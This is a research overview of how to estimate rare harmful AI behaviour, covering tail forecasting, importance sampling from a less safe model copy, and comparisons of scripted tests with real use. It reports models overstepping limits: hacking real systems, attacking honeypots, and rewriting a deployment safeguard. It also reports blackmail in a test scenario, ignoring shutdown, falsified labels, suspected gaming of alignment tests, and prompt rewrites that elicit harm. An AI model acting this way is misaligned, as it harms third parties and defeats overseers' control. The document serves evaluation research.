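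Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. For four Claude models, the researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the first method.

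Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because a model can calculate that without writing any answers, but real answers can give the same information in many wordings. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword. Estimates for the riskiest query were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. That is encouraging, but this test covered an easier range, since a few hundred answers are too few to detect an elicitation probability of one in a million.

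The riskiest query also says little by itself about prevalence. If one query in 100,000 succeeds once in 60 attempts, it adds a sixtieth of a failure per 100,000 queries, and thousands of less risky queries may add more. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries gets one answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The average error here was about 20× with 1,000 test queries, which were written to obtain dangerous instructions. The method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test set, so a forecast for ordinary use would need a test set from ordinary use.

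In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that the forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested. They gave the models WildChat prompts labeled "toxic" and measured risk as the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a line fitted to 250 prompts underestimated the highest risk among 2,050 others by a factor of about 60.

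They identify two causes that depend on the model. The scores may not follow a straight line far enough, or the test set may lack a rare and dangerous kind of input. In an experiment on the second cause, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts ended in text that an algorithm had optimised to extract it. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the scores of the milder prompts could not be expected to predict the effect of the optimised ones.

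When a forecast is fitted to ten scores, noise in the fit makes it too high on average, which may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high more often than too low. Evaluators can't rely on this as a safety margin, because missing a kind of input can easily lower the forecast by more than the noise raises it.

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by fine-tuning the model so that the line fits, rather than by changing the forecast. This cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold in the password game and about threefold on the toxic prompts, where they tried to change the model as little as possible. The training needs a large set of prompts like those in deployment, so it can't help with kinds of input that nobody has thought of. Schwarzer and Niekum acknowledge that it may also teach a model to lower its risk score without becoming safer. They checked for this in the password game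 by sampling longer replies, and the trained model never leaked the password.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Forecasts of this kind need accurate elicitation probabilities, and measuring a probability of one in 100,000 by sampling the model directly takes hundreds of thousands of answers to a single query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to reduce the number of answers needed. They make a less safe copy of the model, sample answers from it, and correct for its higher rate of harmful answers.

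To make the copy, they compare the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. This gives them a direction associated with refusal, which they partly remove while the copy writes. For each answer x, the original model has some probability p(x) of writing it and the copy has another, q(x). Both are easy to calculate, because a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. With h(x) = 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k answers is

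harm probability ≈ (1/k) × Σ [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers from the copy are harmful, and the copy was 10,000 times as likely as the original model to write each of them. Each harmful answer then counts as 1/10,000 of an answer, so the original's estimated rate of harmful answers is 1 in 100,000. A sample of 1,000 answers from the original would almost certainly contain no harmful ones.

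Estimates are noisy when the copy differs too much from the original. To limit the difference, Angell and colleagues had the copy generate only the first part of each answer. The original generated the rest, which left the weight unchanged because the two probabilities are equal there. They also mixed some of the original's probabilities into the copy's, and used a tenth of the queries to choose the settings.

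The test covered 313 harmful requests and five open models. Checking only one answer per request is misleading. In the brute-force results, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely answer, but with 74.0% at least once in 10,000 attempts. Importance sampling generally matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

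That is a useful saving, but the check does not extend to very rare events. A sample of 10,000 brute-force answers per query is too small to verify an estimate far below one in 10,000, and the comparison leaves out queries for which brute force found no harm. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and while they may be right, they rest on the theory alone.

The theory requires that the copy be able to write every harmful answer the original could. Mixing in the original's probabilities guarantees this formally, but the guarantee can be very weak in practice. If a tenth of the probability of each token comes from the original, the largest possible weight grows tenfold with every token, reaching 10²⁰ after 20 tokens (own derivation). Suppose the original sometimes causes harm because it misreads a question, while the copy causes harm because it has stopped refusing. A thousand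 answers from the copy may include none of these misreadings, and the estimate would then look stable but be far too low.

The probability of a harmful answer can also be very different for another wording of the same request. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways, without trying to make the rewrites more effective at eliciting harmful answers. One request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated chance of about 1 in 8 million of getting a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, while the estimate for its most effective rewrite was 28%. Direct sampling confirmed the effect. In 100 attempts per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of a subset of the original requests and to 61% of their most effective rewrites.

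To estimate prevalence, the evaluator would still have to draw many contexts from real use and run the procedure on each. The procedure removes most of the noise from the model's random choices, but it doesn't reduce the noise from which contexts were sampled. It would help a lot if nearly every context carried a tiny risk of failure, but hardly at all if one context in ten million caused failure every time.

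The method also needs access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators usually lack for commercial models. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason before answering. Applying it to agents would be harder, and Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous. A less safe copy of a coding agent would need a well-isolated environment.

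Newer methods try to avoid some of these problems. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses only the original model, so nobody has to build an unsafe copy. The method periodically shifts effort towards partly written answers that look more likely to end in the failure. Someone still has to decide how to judge that likelihood. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that the ideal guide would be each unfinished answer's probability of ending in failure, but that anyone who could calculate this would already know the failure rate. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still in its infancy.

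### Dangerous drivers in simulated traffic

Engineers who test self-driving cars have worked on the same problem for longer. Crashes are so rare that a car might have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to show that it is as safe as a human driver. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) cut this distance by adding dangerous manoeuvres to otherwise ordinary traffic and reweighting the results.

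Feng and colleagues began with recordings of real driving in Michigan. In their highway simulation, every car takes one of 33 actions each second: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 levels of acceleration. They counted how often real drivers took each action at given speeds and distances, and made the simulated cars take them at the same rates.

The program then looks for moments when another car could endanger the one under test. For each manoeuvre a nearby car could make, it multiplies the probability that a real driver would make it by the estimated chance that it would cause a crash, then adds up the results for each car. It makes the car with the highest total choose dangerous manoeuvres more often than a real driver would, while the others drive normally. In the experiments, the program adjusted fewer than 2% of nearby cars' manoeuvres.

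The program then weights each adjusted manoeuvre in the usual way. If real drivers cut in once in 10,000 such moments and the test makes this happen half the time, the weight is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. When a crash follows several adjusted manoeuvres, the program multiplies their weights.

Feng and colleagues tried this on two simulated self-driving systems. The safer one crashed in 4.6% of the 400-metre test drives, compared with about one in six million in ordinary simulated traffic (own calculation). After reweighting, the rates of all five types of crash matched those from ordinary traffic to within the test's precision. The method needed about 23,000 drives, compared with 141 million in ordinary traffic. For the other system, it reduced the number of drives about 500-fold.

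The group later used the method on test tracks, where a real car drove among virtual ones. According to the University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), this can cut the required test miles by 99.99%. The researchers trained the virtual drivers only on the dangerous moments in traffic data, leaving out the long stretches of ordinary driving.

The reweighting works well because Feng and colleagues know both probabilities in every weight. A few speeds and distances describe each situation, there are only 33 actions, and millions of recorded moments show how often drivers take each one. The result is still only as accurate as the traffic model. The simulated drivers choose their manoeuvres independently of one another each second, and the recordings came from dry roads in daylight. The closely matching crash rates come from two versions of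 the simulation, so they don't show that either version matches a real motorway.

Nobody can count users' messages in this way, because most long messages occur only once. Angell and colleagues can calculate exact weights because they reweight the model's answers, and the model supplies the probabilities. For longer conversations they propose simulating the user, but the result then describes conversations with simulated rather than real users, and exact weights for the model's answers can't correct for that difference.

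Longer interactions make this worse. Feng and colleagues explain that the error of ordinary importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of choices the evaluator adjusts, so they adjust only a few. Rewriting every message in a conversation means adjusting hundreds of choices.

Evaluators of AI agents could still use the method for events that are easy to count, such as tool failures. Suppose logs show that a tool times out in one session in 1,000. An evaluator could replay recorded sessions and insert a time-out in half of them. Misbehaviour in a session with a time-out would get a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and misbehaviour in any other session a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. The evaluator would see 500 times as many time-outs as in a random sample and could still estimate the overall rate of misbehaviour. But the inserted time-outs would have to occur in the same circumstances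 as real ones. If real time-outs mostly happen during large outages, when several tools fail together, a single time-out in a session where the other tools work would get the wrong weight.

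## Do scripted tests and recorded use give the same verdict?

Researchers have tested only a few groups of models with both scripted scenarios and recorded use. The results have mostly matched on which model behaves better, but not on how much better.

### WildChat and Petri

Sheahan and Carroll took 10,000 WildChat conversations and had 15 models from four developers write the next reply to each. GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without a list of behaviours to look for. They compared the results with a chart of Petri scores that Jan Leike of Anthropic had published in January 2026. Eleven models appeared in both.

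The two rankings had a correlation of 0.973, where 1 would mean the same order, and they agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. So ten of the eleven models came in the same order in both rankings, and the other model was two places higher in one than in the other (own calculation).

This is surprising, because the two tests have little in common. Petri's auditor can spend 30 turns building a situation in which a model might deceive someone or resist oversight. About two thirds of the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

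Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for why the rankings agree. Models may differ in some general safety trait that affects both how they answer a homework question and how they respond to a threat of shutdown. If so, ordinary chats provide evidence about how models behave in dangerous situations that rarely occur in those chats. Alternatively, Petri's overall scores may depend largely on ordinary failures that can occur in an audit on any subject, such as inventing facts, complying too readily or following instructions badly. Then both rankings mostly measure everyday quality, and their agreement is not evidence about rare, serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

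The rankings may also agree because newer models did better on both tests. If models improve at nearly everything from year to year, even two unrelated tests will rank them in a similar order. Comparing models released at about the same time would reduce this problem.

An evaluator could first check whether the WildChat ranking matches the Petri ranking on deception and resistance to oversight alone, among models that are about equally prone to ordinary failures. A match would support a general trait. But 11 models are too few for such a fine analysis, since a rank correlation must exceed about 0.6 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. An experiment would be more convincing. A developer could train a model to invent fewer facts and follow instructions better, without changing anything else, then rerun both tests. If Petri's overall score improved while its scores for deception and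 resistance to oversight stayed the same, ordinary failures would be the better explanation.

The 0.973 figure is also less reliable than it looks. Some points on Leike's chart had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll inferred the models' names from their release dates. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Switching the judge to OpenAI's o3 reversed the order of only 5 of the 105 pairs among all 15 models, but o3 could easily share the same bias.

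### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

A ranking doesn't show how large the differences between models are. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on nearly every alignment test, so the rankings from those tests would almost all agree. But the reductions in unwanted behaviour ranged from less than a third to 100%.

OpenAI designed the hacking challenge with a trap, or honeypot, after an incident earlier in 2026. Its models were working on hard problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The challenge uses the hardest of those problems, and the trap is a server that holds a second copy of the answer. Astra never attacked that server, and it solved the actual problem in 1.3% of its runs.

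The table compares this with other results from the card.

| Behaviour | Sol | Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking the honeypot | 55.4% | 0% | – |
| Obeying improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% | – |
| Trying to get round a safety monitor's refusal | 5% | 0% | – |
| Working around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% | 3.4× |
| Causing harm in workplace software | 18.8% | 3.4% | 5.5× |
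| The same, with rules on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% | 2.7× |
| Severity-3 actions in simulated Codex use | 0.135% | 0.063% | 2.1× |
| Severity-1 or severity-2 behaviour in simulated Codex use | 19.46% | 13.62% | 1.4× |

Only the last two rows come from replayed sessions. The workplace tests use realistic email, messaging and sales software, but they are also scripted, with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. Harm in these tests includes unauthorised purchases and leaked data. So the table doesn't split neatly between big improvements in scripted tests and small ones in real use.

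Severity-3 actions, which were already very rare, fell by about half, while two behaviours that Sol showed in more than half of its runs disappeared. A uniform improvement would not produce this pattern. If Astra's training had cut the odds of every kind of misbehaviour by the same factor, the rates of the rarest behaviours would have fallen by the largest factor (own derivation).

The improvement in Codex may be smaller than it looks, because the monitor relies partly on the model's reasoning, and Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating material. An attack on a server, by contrast, is visible whatever the model writes. The monitor also flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, so not everything in Codex improved.

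### Did training fix only what OpenAI tested?

Some critics point out that the improvement was complete in tests that resemble the Hugging Face incident but only partial in more ordinary work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of misaligned AI, suggested that Astra may be at least as inclined as Sol to pursue a high score at the user's expense, but may have learned that graders catch more kinds of cheating. If so, training away each failure that OpenAI finds would improve its test results without changing the underlying motive.

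On 9 September, six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added an explanation of how the tests relate to training. It said that training had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions when they came up in other tasks, but that it had not built honeypot training tasks to target this test or recreate the incident. The honeypot was meant to show whether the model would also avoid such actions when given an unfamiliar opportunity. OpenAI also said that it had built the tests involving warnings and the safety monitor after Astra's training was complete, and that a rate of zero on two planted servers provides limited evidence about other tasks.

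If accurate, this account rules out the crudest version of the criticism, that OpenAI trained Astra on the test itself, but not Greenblatt's version. Penalising the cheating that a grader notices could teach a model not to cheat at all, or only not to cheat where a grader will notice. The tests built after training don't settle which of these happened, because one rate fell to zero and the other only to 19%.

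The tests may also measure different things. A model is unlikely to break into a server because it misunderstood a request, but many of the severe actions in Codex involved going too far with a legitimate request. In one simulated task, a user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes directly from an unreviewed branch of the code. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so Astra rewrote the deployment script to make an exception. The user had asked for the deployment but hadn't said that Astra could change the safeguard. A model could learn never to attack a server and still be poor at judging what a user has permitted.

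In two sets of tests, much of the misbehaviour depended on unclear permission, which supports this explanation. In the workplace tests, Sol caused harm less than half as often when it had rules on when to ask the user. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking challenges, Astra almost stopped attacking outside projects when the rules more explicitly excluded the internet.

However, the institute's result also creates a problem for this explanation. Its test and OpenAI's honeypot are quite similar. Both combine a very hard hacking challenge with a tempting target that the rules don't explicitly forbid, but Astra attacked in 12% of runs in one and never in the other. Unclear permission can't explain that difference, but a narrow fix could, as could Astra's frequent suspicion that the institute's environment was simulated. New traps that don't resemble the incident, built by outsiders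 after training, would be a better test of the critics' explanation.

### The same kind of situation in a test and in use

A honeypot differs from ordinary coding in both the situation and the setting, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of either. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a more direct comparison of how models responded to warnings in real use and in comparable test cases. Models that often reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor them respected warnings more often in real use than in the tests.

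This is the opposite of the usual worry about evaluation awareness. OpenAI's experiments suggest that a model's belief about what a test is for may help explain the gap. For example, a model might try to get around a block on a file to show that it can if it thinks the blocked file is a puzzle, but ask permission if it thinks the file belongs to a real colleague.

Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. The order of the models was also similar in WildChat and Petri, but this comparison is stronger evidence because it covers the same kind of behaviour in tests and real use. A developer could therefore use such a test to choose between two models even if it gave the wrong rate for both. But there could be exceptions, such as a new model that guesses the purpose of the tests more accurately than its predecessors.

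### Apes, desserts and blackmail

Some researchers doubt that contrived scenarios reveal a model's natural tendencies. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares studies of AI scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't want, with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and her trainers took this as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. Terrace found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs.

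Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think that evaluators can make a similar mistake. In one well-known test by Anthropic, a model learned from an email that an employee was having an affair and sometimes used this for blackmail. The scenario put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways to reach its goal. The result shows that models can blackmail people, but it is little evidence of how inclined they are to do so or how often they would in real use.

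They also argue that a frightening story can make a dull result look important. A model told both to finish its task at all costs and to shut itself down may sometimes ignore the shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert may waver in the same way after learning that another is better, but people wouldn't see that as a threat to humanity.

One argument for scripted tests is that evaluators can't wait for rare, high-stakes situations to occur, so they have to construct them. Summerfield and colleagues respond to a version of this argument, in which a single example is enough for someone worried about the worst case. They give the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. The call could be cheating or an honest mistake, and an observer needs to see more calls to know which. They agree that examples can draw attention to a risk, but they want to know how often the behaviour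 recurs and under what conditions.

Events in 2026 strengthened the case for constructing situations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened during hacking tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and other tests, and found no other case as severe. That is about one incident in 120 million, so an evaluator sampling at random would almost certainly have missed all four.

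The rate was very different in a situation that gave the model an opportunity to act outside the intended scope. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking challenge that the UK AI Security Institute gave to Claude Mythos 5, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took out-of-scope actions that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be from about 10% to 36% (own calculation).

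The two figures are compatible, because most of the 481 million transcripts presumably offered no similar opportunity. Neither gives a rate for ordinary use, so Summerfield and colleagues' point about prevalence still applies.

Their comparison of a model with an actor is less convincing. They argue that behaviour in a fictional scenario doesn't predict behaviour outside it, just as playing a gangster on stage doesn't make an actor a gangster. But the setting in these incidents was connected to the real world, so a model's actions had real consequences whether or not it took the setting for fiction.

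Scripted tests can also include the controls that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. For example, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs of the simulated research task. As a control, Apollo Research ran the task 20,000 times with a prompt that explained the harm inaccurate data would cause, and Astra falsified no labels. At the rate without that explanation, about 34 of those runs would have contained false labels. Astra's behaviour depended on whether the prompt explained this harm, which a single alarming transcript could not have shown. But such controls can't show how often real users would create the same conditions.

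### Clean results on everyday tasks

Critics of the Astra card also make the opposite complaint, that good behaviour in everyday work is poor evidence of how a model will behave in dangerous situations. A model that misbehaved only when the stakes were high and detection was unlikely would do well in almost any sample of ordinary tasks. More realistic tasks would not solve this, because the sample would still contain few opportunities for serious harm.

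The monitor found no severity-4 actions, the kind that belong to a broader misaligned plan, in 54,218 simulated Codex tasks. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a rate of up to about 5.5 per 100,000, even if the monitor misses nothing. If a real opportunity for sabotage arises in one task in 10,000, the sample would contain about five. A model that took one in five such opportunities would have about a one in three chance of committing no sabotage in the sample (own calculation). If such opportunities arise only in kinds of work that the sample leaves out, finding no sabotage is no evidence of whether the model would take them.

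Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reflects this distinction by treating misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour separately from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It claims that severe, undiscovered misalignment of the pervasive kind is very unlikely. For the context-dependent kind, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it lists among its limitations that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. It seems right to make the stronger claim about pervasive misalignment, because a broad set of ordinary tests has a good chance of finding a fault that shows up everywhere and a much poorer chance of finding one that needs a particular trigger.

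Even the claim about pervasive misalignment depends on models behaving naturally in tests. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledges models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, which would weaken the tests as evidence. Anthropic also says that models may understand its monitoring better than researchers think. If so, a clean record in monitored use would be weaker evidence too.

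### What assessors conclude from mixed evidence

Despite his criticism of the tests, Greenblatt's best guess is that Astra is more aligned than Sol, though he thinks it games alignment tests more often. He also thinks misalignment in OpenAI's models has been growing, so an improvement on Sol is not very reassuring. He wants independent assessors to check whether training at OpenAI and other leading developers removes bad motives or merely hides them.

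METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached a similarly divided conclusion about Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

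Jurkovic and colleagues could agree with Anthropic's conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it, because catastrophic harm requires both the ability and the inclination to cause it. Evidence that a model lacks the ability can justify a low estimate of risk, however uncertain its inclinations are. But this reassurance weakens as models become more capable. If the next model can do much more, a developer will need far better evidence about what it is inclined to do, and Jurkovic and colleagues doubt that current methods provide it.

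The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it did not independently test the models. Anthropic could have redacted parts of the review or blocked its publication but did neither, and METR's conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review. After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, the reviewers thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

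## How should a mixed evaluation set be assembled, and can outsiders build one?

A mixed evaluation set combines recorded conversations, which show how often failures occur, with scripted scenarios for situations that the records lack. It makes sense to start with the records, because an evaluator has to decide what kind of use they should represent before identifying what is missing.

### Choosing the items

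The evaluator first defines the population of use. For the maker of a coding agent, this might be every session by paying customers in November. The evaluator then lists what the sample will leave out, such as customers who have refused permission, and estimates how much traffic each exclusion removes.

Excluding sessions for technical reasons can change the population a lot. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) started with 8,866 public coding sessions. It needed sessions that could be replayed exactly, so it dropped those with missing files, private dependencies or unrecoverable code. It also dropped sessions that changed no code, and developers with fewer than three usable tasks. That left 206 sessions from 13 developers. Even if a model never misbehaved in 206 sessions, its true rate of misbehavior could be as high as about 1.5% (own calculation), and 13 developers are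 too few to represent programmers in general.

The second step is to draw a uniform random sample for estimating prevalence. The evaluator can sample either turns or whole sessions, and the choice affects how much weight long sessions get. Suppose 90 of every 100 sessions have one turn and the other ten have 20 turns each. The ten long sessions then contain 69% of the turns. Williams and colleagues sampled turns, which suits a rate per 100,000 turns. Sessions would be a better unit for harm that builds up slowly, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot.

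A uniform sample will contain few conversations about suicide or weapons, so the evaluator adds more from such sensitive groups and stores a weight with each item to correct for the oversampling. The weights are correct only if a fixed rule sorted every conversation into a group before anyone drew the sample. If a reviewer adds a conversation because it looks alarming, it can still be a useful test, but it can't count towards prevalence estimates because nobody knows how likely it was to be chosen.

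Scripted scenarios are added last, to cover situations that the records can't contain, such as a request to send an email when the old model had no email tool, and situations too rare to appear in a sample of practical size. Where a planned use has no records at, all, the evaluator can start from experts' descriptions of it, as Choong and colleagues did in finance. People in the field reviewed the scenario titles and descriptions first, then the users, risks and metrics, and finally the full narratives. This order makes sense because rejecting an implausible idea takes less work before it becomes a five-page story.

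### The same task in three settings

If a model misbehaves more in the scripted part than in the recorded part, the scripted tasks may be harder, or the model may behave differently because the setting is artificial. To separate the two effects, the evaluator needs matched items, which present the same task in scripted, replayed and, where safe, live form.

Suppose a coding agent works around a safeguard in 12% of scripted runs but in only 1% of real ones. The scripted runs involve an urgent deployment that the safeguard blocks, while the real ones mostly involve routine clean-up. The evaluator runs both tasks in all three forms and gets these invented results:

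| Task | Scripted | Replayed | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent deployment | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Routine clean-up | 3% | 1.5% | 1% |

In every setting, the urgent task produces four times as many workarounds as the routine one. For both tasks, the scripted form produces three times as many as the live form. The original 12-fold difference is therefore the task's factor of 4 multiplied by the setting's factor of 3. An evaluator who attributed the whole difference to the artificial setting would expect a 1% rate for urgent deployments in real use, but the true rate is 4%.

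Most of the setting's effect comes from the invented text and files, since replacing them with recorded ones in the replayed form halves the rate. The smaller drop from replayed to live may come from simulated tools.

Real results will seldom be this tidy. If the setting tripled the rate for one task and had no effect on the other, the evaluator could not apply one correction to all the other scripted scenarios. Measuring small rates also takes many runs. Ten workarounds in 1,000 live runs are compatible with a true rate from 0.5% to 1.8% (own calculation), so 1,000 runs of each form would not reliably separate 1.5% from 1%.

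The easiest way to make a matched pair is to take a real session and write a scripted version with the same request, permissions and obstacle but new names and files. Public benchmarks already contain something similar. *SWE-Together* (2026) uses coding sessions that developers had released openly and, according to *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), turns them into tasks that an agent can carry out, with a simulated user based on the original one.

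The live form is the hardest to arrange, because nobody should run an unreleased model on a company's real deployment system. A developer could have its staff try the task on a disposable copy of the system, or wait until after release and pick out real sessions where the same obstacle came up. These later sessions will match less closely, because users differ in how they phrase the request and how much they let the agent do.

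### A scripted event in a real session

A hybrid item is the opening part of a recorded real session with one scripted event inserted. For example, an evaluator might take a recording of an agent fixing a web page and add a file that contains a colleague's password. Almost everything the model reads is then real, but the evaluator still controls the event being tested.

Kissane and colleagues came close to this when they planted impossible tests in real code, although the auditor still wrote the user's messages. When the available codebases were less relevant to the task, the audits were only slightly less realistic, but the auditor more often ignored the real code and invented its own.

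The inserted event can reveal the test in several ways. It may contradict the prefix, for instance if the agent listed a folder's contents five minutes earlier and the password file wasn't there. It may be too convenient, with the password appearing just after the agent's own login fails. Or it may be suspicious in itself, as the threat of shutdown was in Kissane and colleagues' audits.

An evaluator can find out which of these is happening by preparing three versions of each prefix: one unchanged, one with a harmless insertion such as a file of lunch orders, and one with the password file. Suppose a model classifies 5% of the unchanged versions as tests, 8% of those with lunch orders and 35% of those with the password. Inserting a file then accounts for about 3 percentage points and the password for another 27. Better editing could remove the 3 points but probably not the 27. If the model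 also classifies 35% of real sessions with a stray password as tests, it is responding to stray passwords in general, and its behaviour in the hybrid may still represent its behaviour in use.

A hybrid item shows what the model does when the event happens. To use the item in a prevalence estimate, the evaluator also needs to weight it by how often the event happens in real use, and that frequency can come only from logs.

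### Keeping the set usable

The recorded part goes out of date, so it should come from the newest traffic available. An older sample can still be useful for seasonal work, such as tax returns or exam revision, if the evaluator reports those results separately.

Near-duplicates need different treatment in different parts of the set. In the scripted part, 50 versions of one scenario are much less informative than 50 different scenarios, so the evaluator should remove most of the versions. In the uniform sample, repetition is part of what the evaluator wants to measure. In Sheahan and Carroll's WildChat sample, for example, deleting all but one of the bare greetings would make every other kind of request look more common than it is. But the evaluator should not count 500 copies of a prompt from one person as 500 independent pieces of evidence. When dividing the data, the evaluator should also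 keep near-duplicates in the same portion, or a grader may be tuned on one copy of a conversation and checked on another.

Evaluation records must stay out of training. A model trained on a recorded session may have memorized how it ended, and may also have learned to behave well at exactly that point. Developers face this risk even with their own data. Williams and colleagues used conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and that permission presumably covers training too. A developer therefore has to set the evaluation records aside before its training teams collect their data.

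Public records are harder to protect because many people publish them for training. An earlier version of DataClaw, a tool that uploads a programmer's conversations with coding agents, was titled *Export your Claude Code conversations to Hugging Face as structured training data*. An outsider can reduce the risk of a model training on the test sessions by using sessions recorded after the model's training ended, or by keeping some newly donated sessions private.

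The evaluator should also freeze the grader before making forecasts. If a serious fault in the grader turns up later, an evaluator who has kept the simulated and real replies can repair the grader and regrade both sets.

Forecasts made before a release are most convincing when outsiders can check their date. Williams and colleagues filed theirs with the Open Science Framework, a public registry. The filing also set the measurement window at 7 to 21 days after the release, so they could not later choose dates that suited the forecasts. When they revised the predictions in April, they left everything else unchanged. Ideally, a filing should include the code and source data as well as the numbers, to make copying errors like the one in the GPT-5.2 baseline easier to catch.

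### Two kinds of result

Suppose the uniform sample contains 10,000 turns with 2 failures, and the scripted part contains 500 scenarios with 150 failures. The pooled failure rate is 1.4%. If the evaluator writes another 500 scenarios and the model fails 150 of those too, the pooled rate rises to 2.7%, although neither the model nor its users have changed.

The evaluator should therefore report 20 failures per 100,000 turns as the prevalence estimate, with its uncertainty, and 30% as a stress result for these scenarios only. The prevalence estimate should include oversampled groups if they are correctly weighted. Matched items can go in a separate table, since they are meant to explain the difference between the other two results. The evaluator should keep these results separate because a single combined number would depend on how many scenarios they happened to write.

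### Consent and privacy

Real conversations often contain private information, and developers, researchers and volunteers have found different ways to get permission to use them. OpenAI relies on a setting in each user's account for permission. For the study by Williams and colleagues, it automatically removed identifying details beforehand and published only totals. For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), a data company paid people who chose to share their ChatGPT or Gemini histories. Many of the conversations concerned money or health, and only authorised researchers could see them. This is a good model for outside evaluators, though people willing to sell their chat history may not be typical either.

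An open release needs more care, because nobody can take it back. *RealCompanion* (2026) released conversations between ten people and a companion app. It kept what they said about their health, since a good reply often depends on it. For this it relied on each participant's explicit consent, as European data-protection law permits for such data. The project replaced names with consistent invented ones and rewrote the participants' words. Even so, it warns that someone may still recognise a person by how they write. The users' consent also does not cover the colleagues, patients or former partners they write about.

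Removing personal details can also spoil a test. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats, 28.2% of conversations contain placeholders such as NAME_1 instead of names. A model may well recognize a prefix containing one of these as research data, so consistent invented names are better. Some material, such as passwords and access keys, has to be removed altogether. Baumann and colleagues used a program to remove these from their coding sessions. To use those sessions to test whether a model misuses a password it finds, an evaluator has to insert a fake one.

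### Who is missing

Permission also determines whose conversations end up in the records. OpenAI's study left out business customers. WildChat attracted people who wanted free access, and collections of shared links contain only what someone was willing to show others.

Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, give good reason to doubt that reweighting a public collection to match the topics of real traffic would be enough to correct for this. They trained classifiers to tell which of seven public collections a conversation came from, using only the user's messages with placeholders removed. The classifiers were right 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

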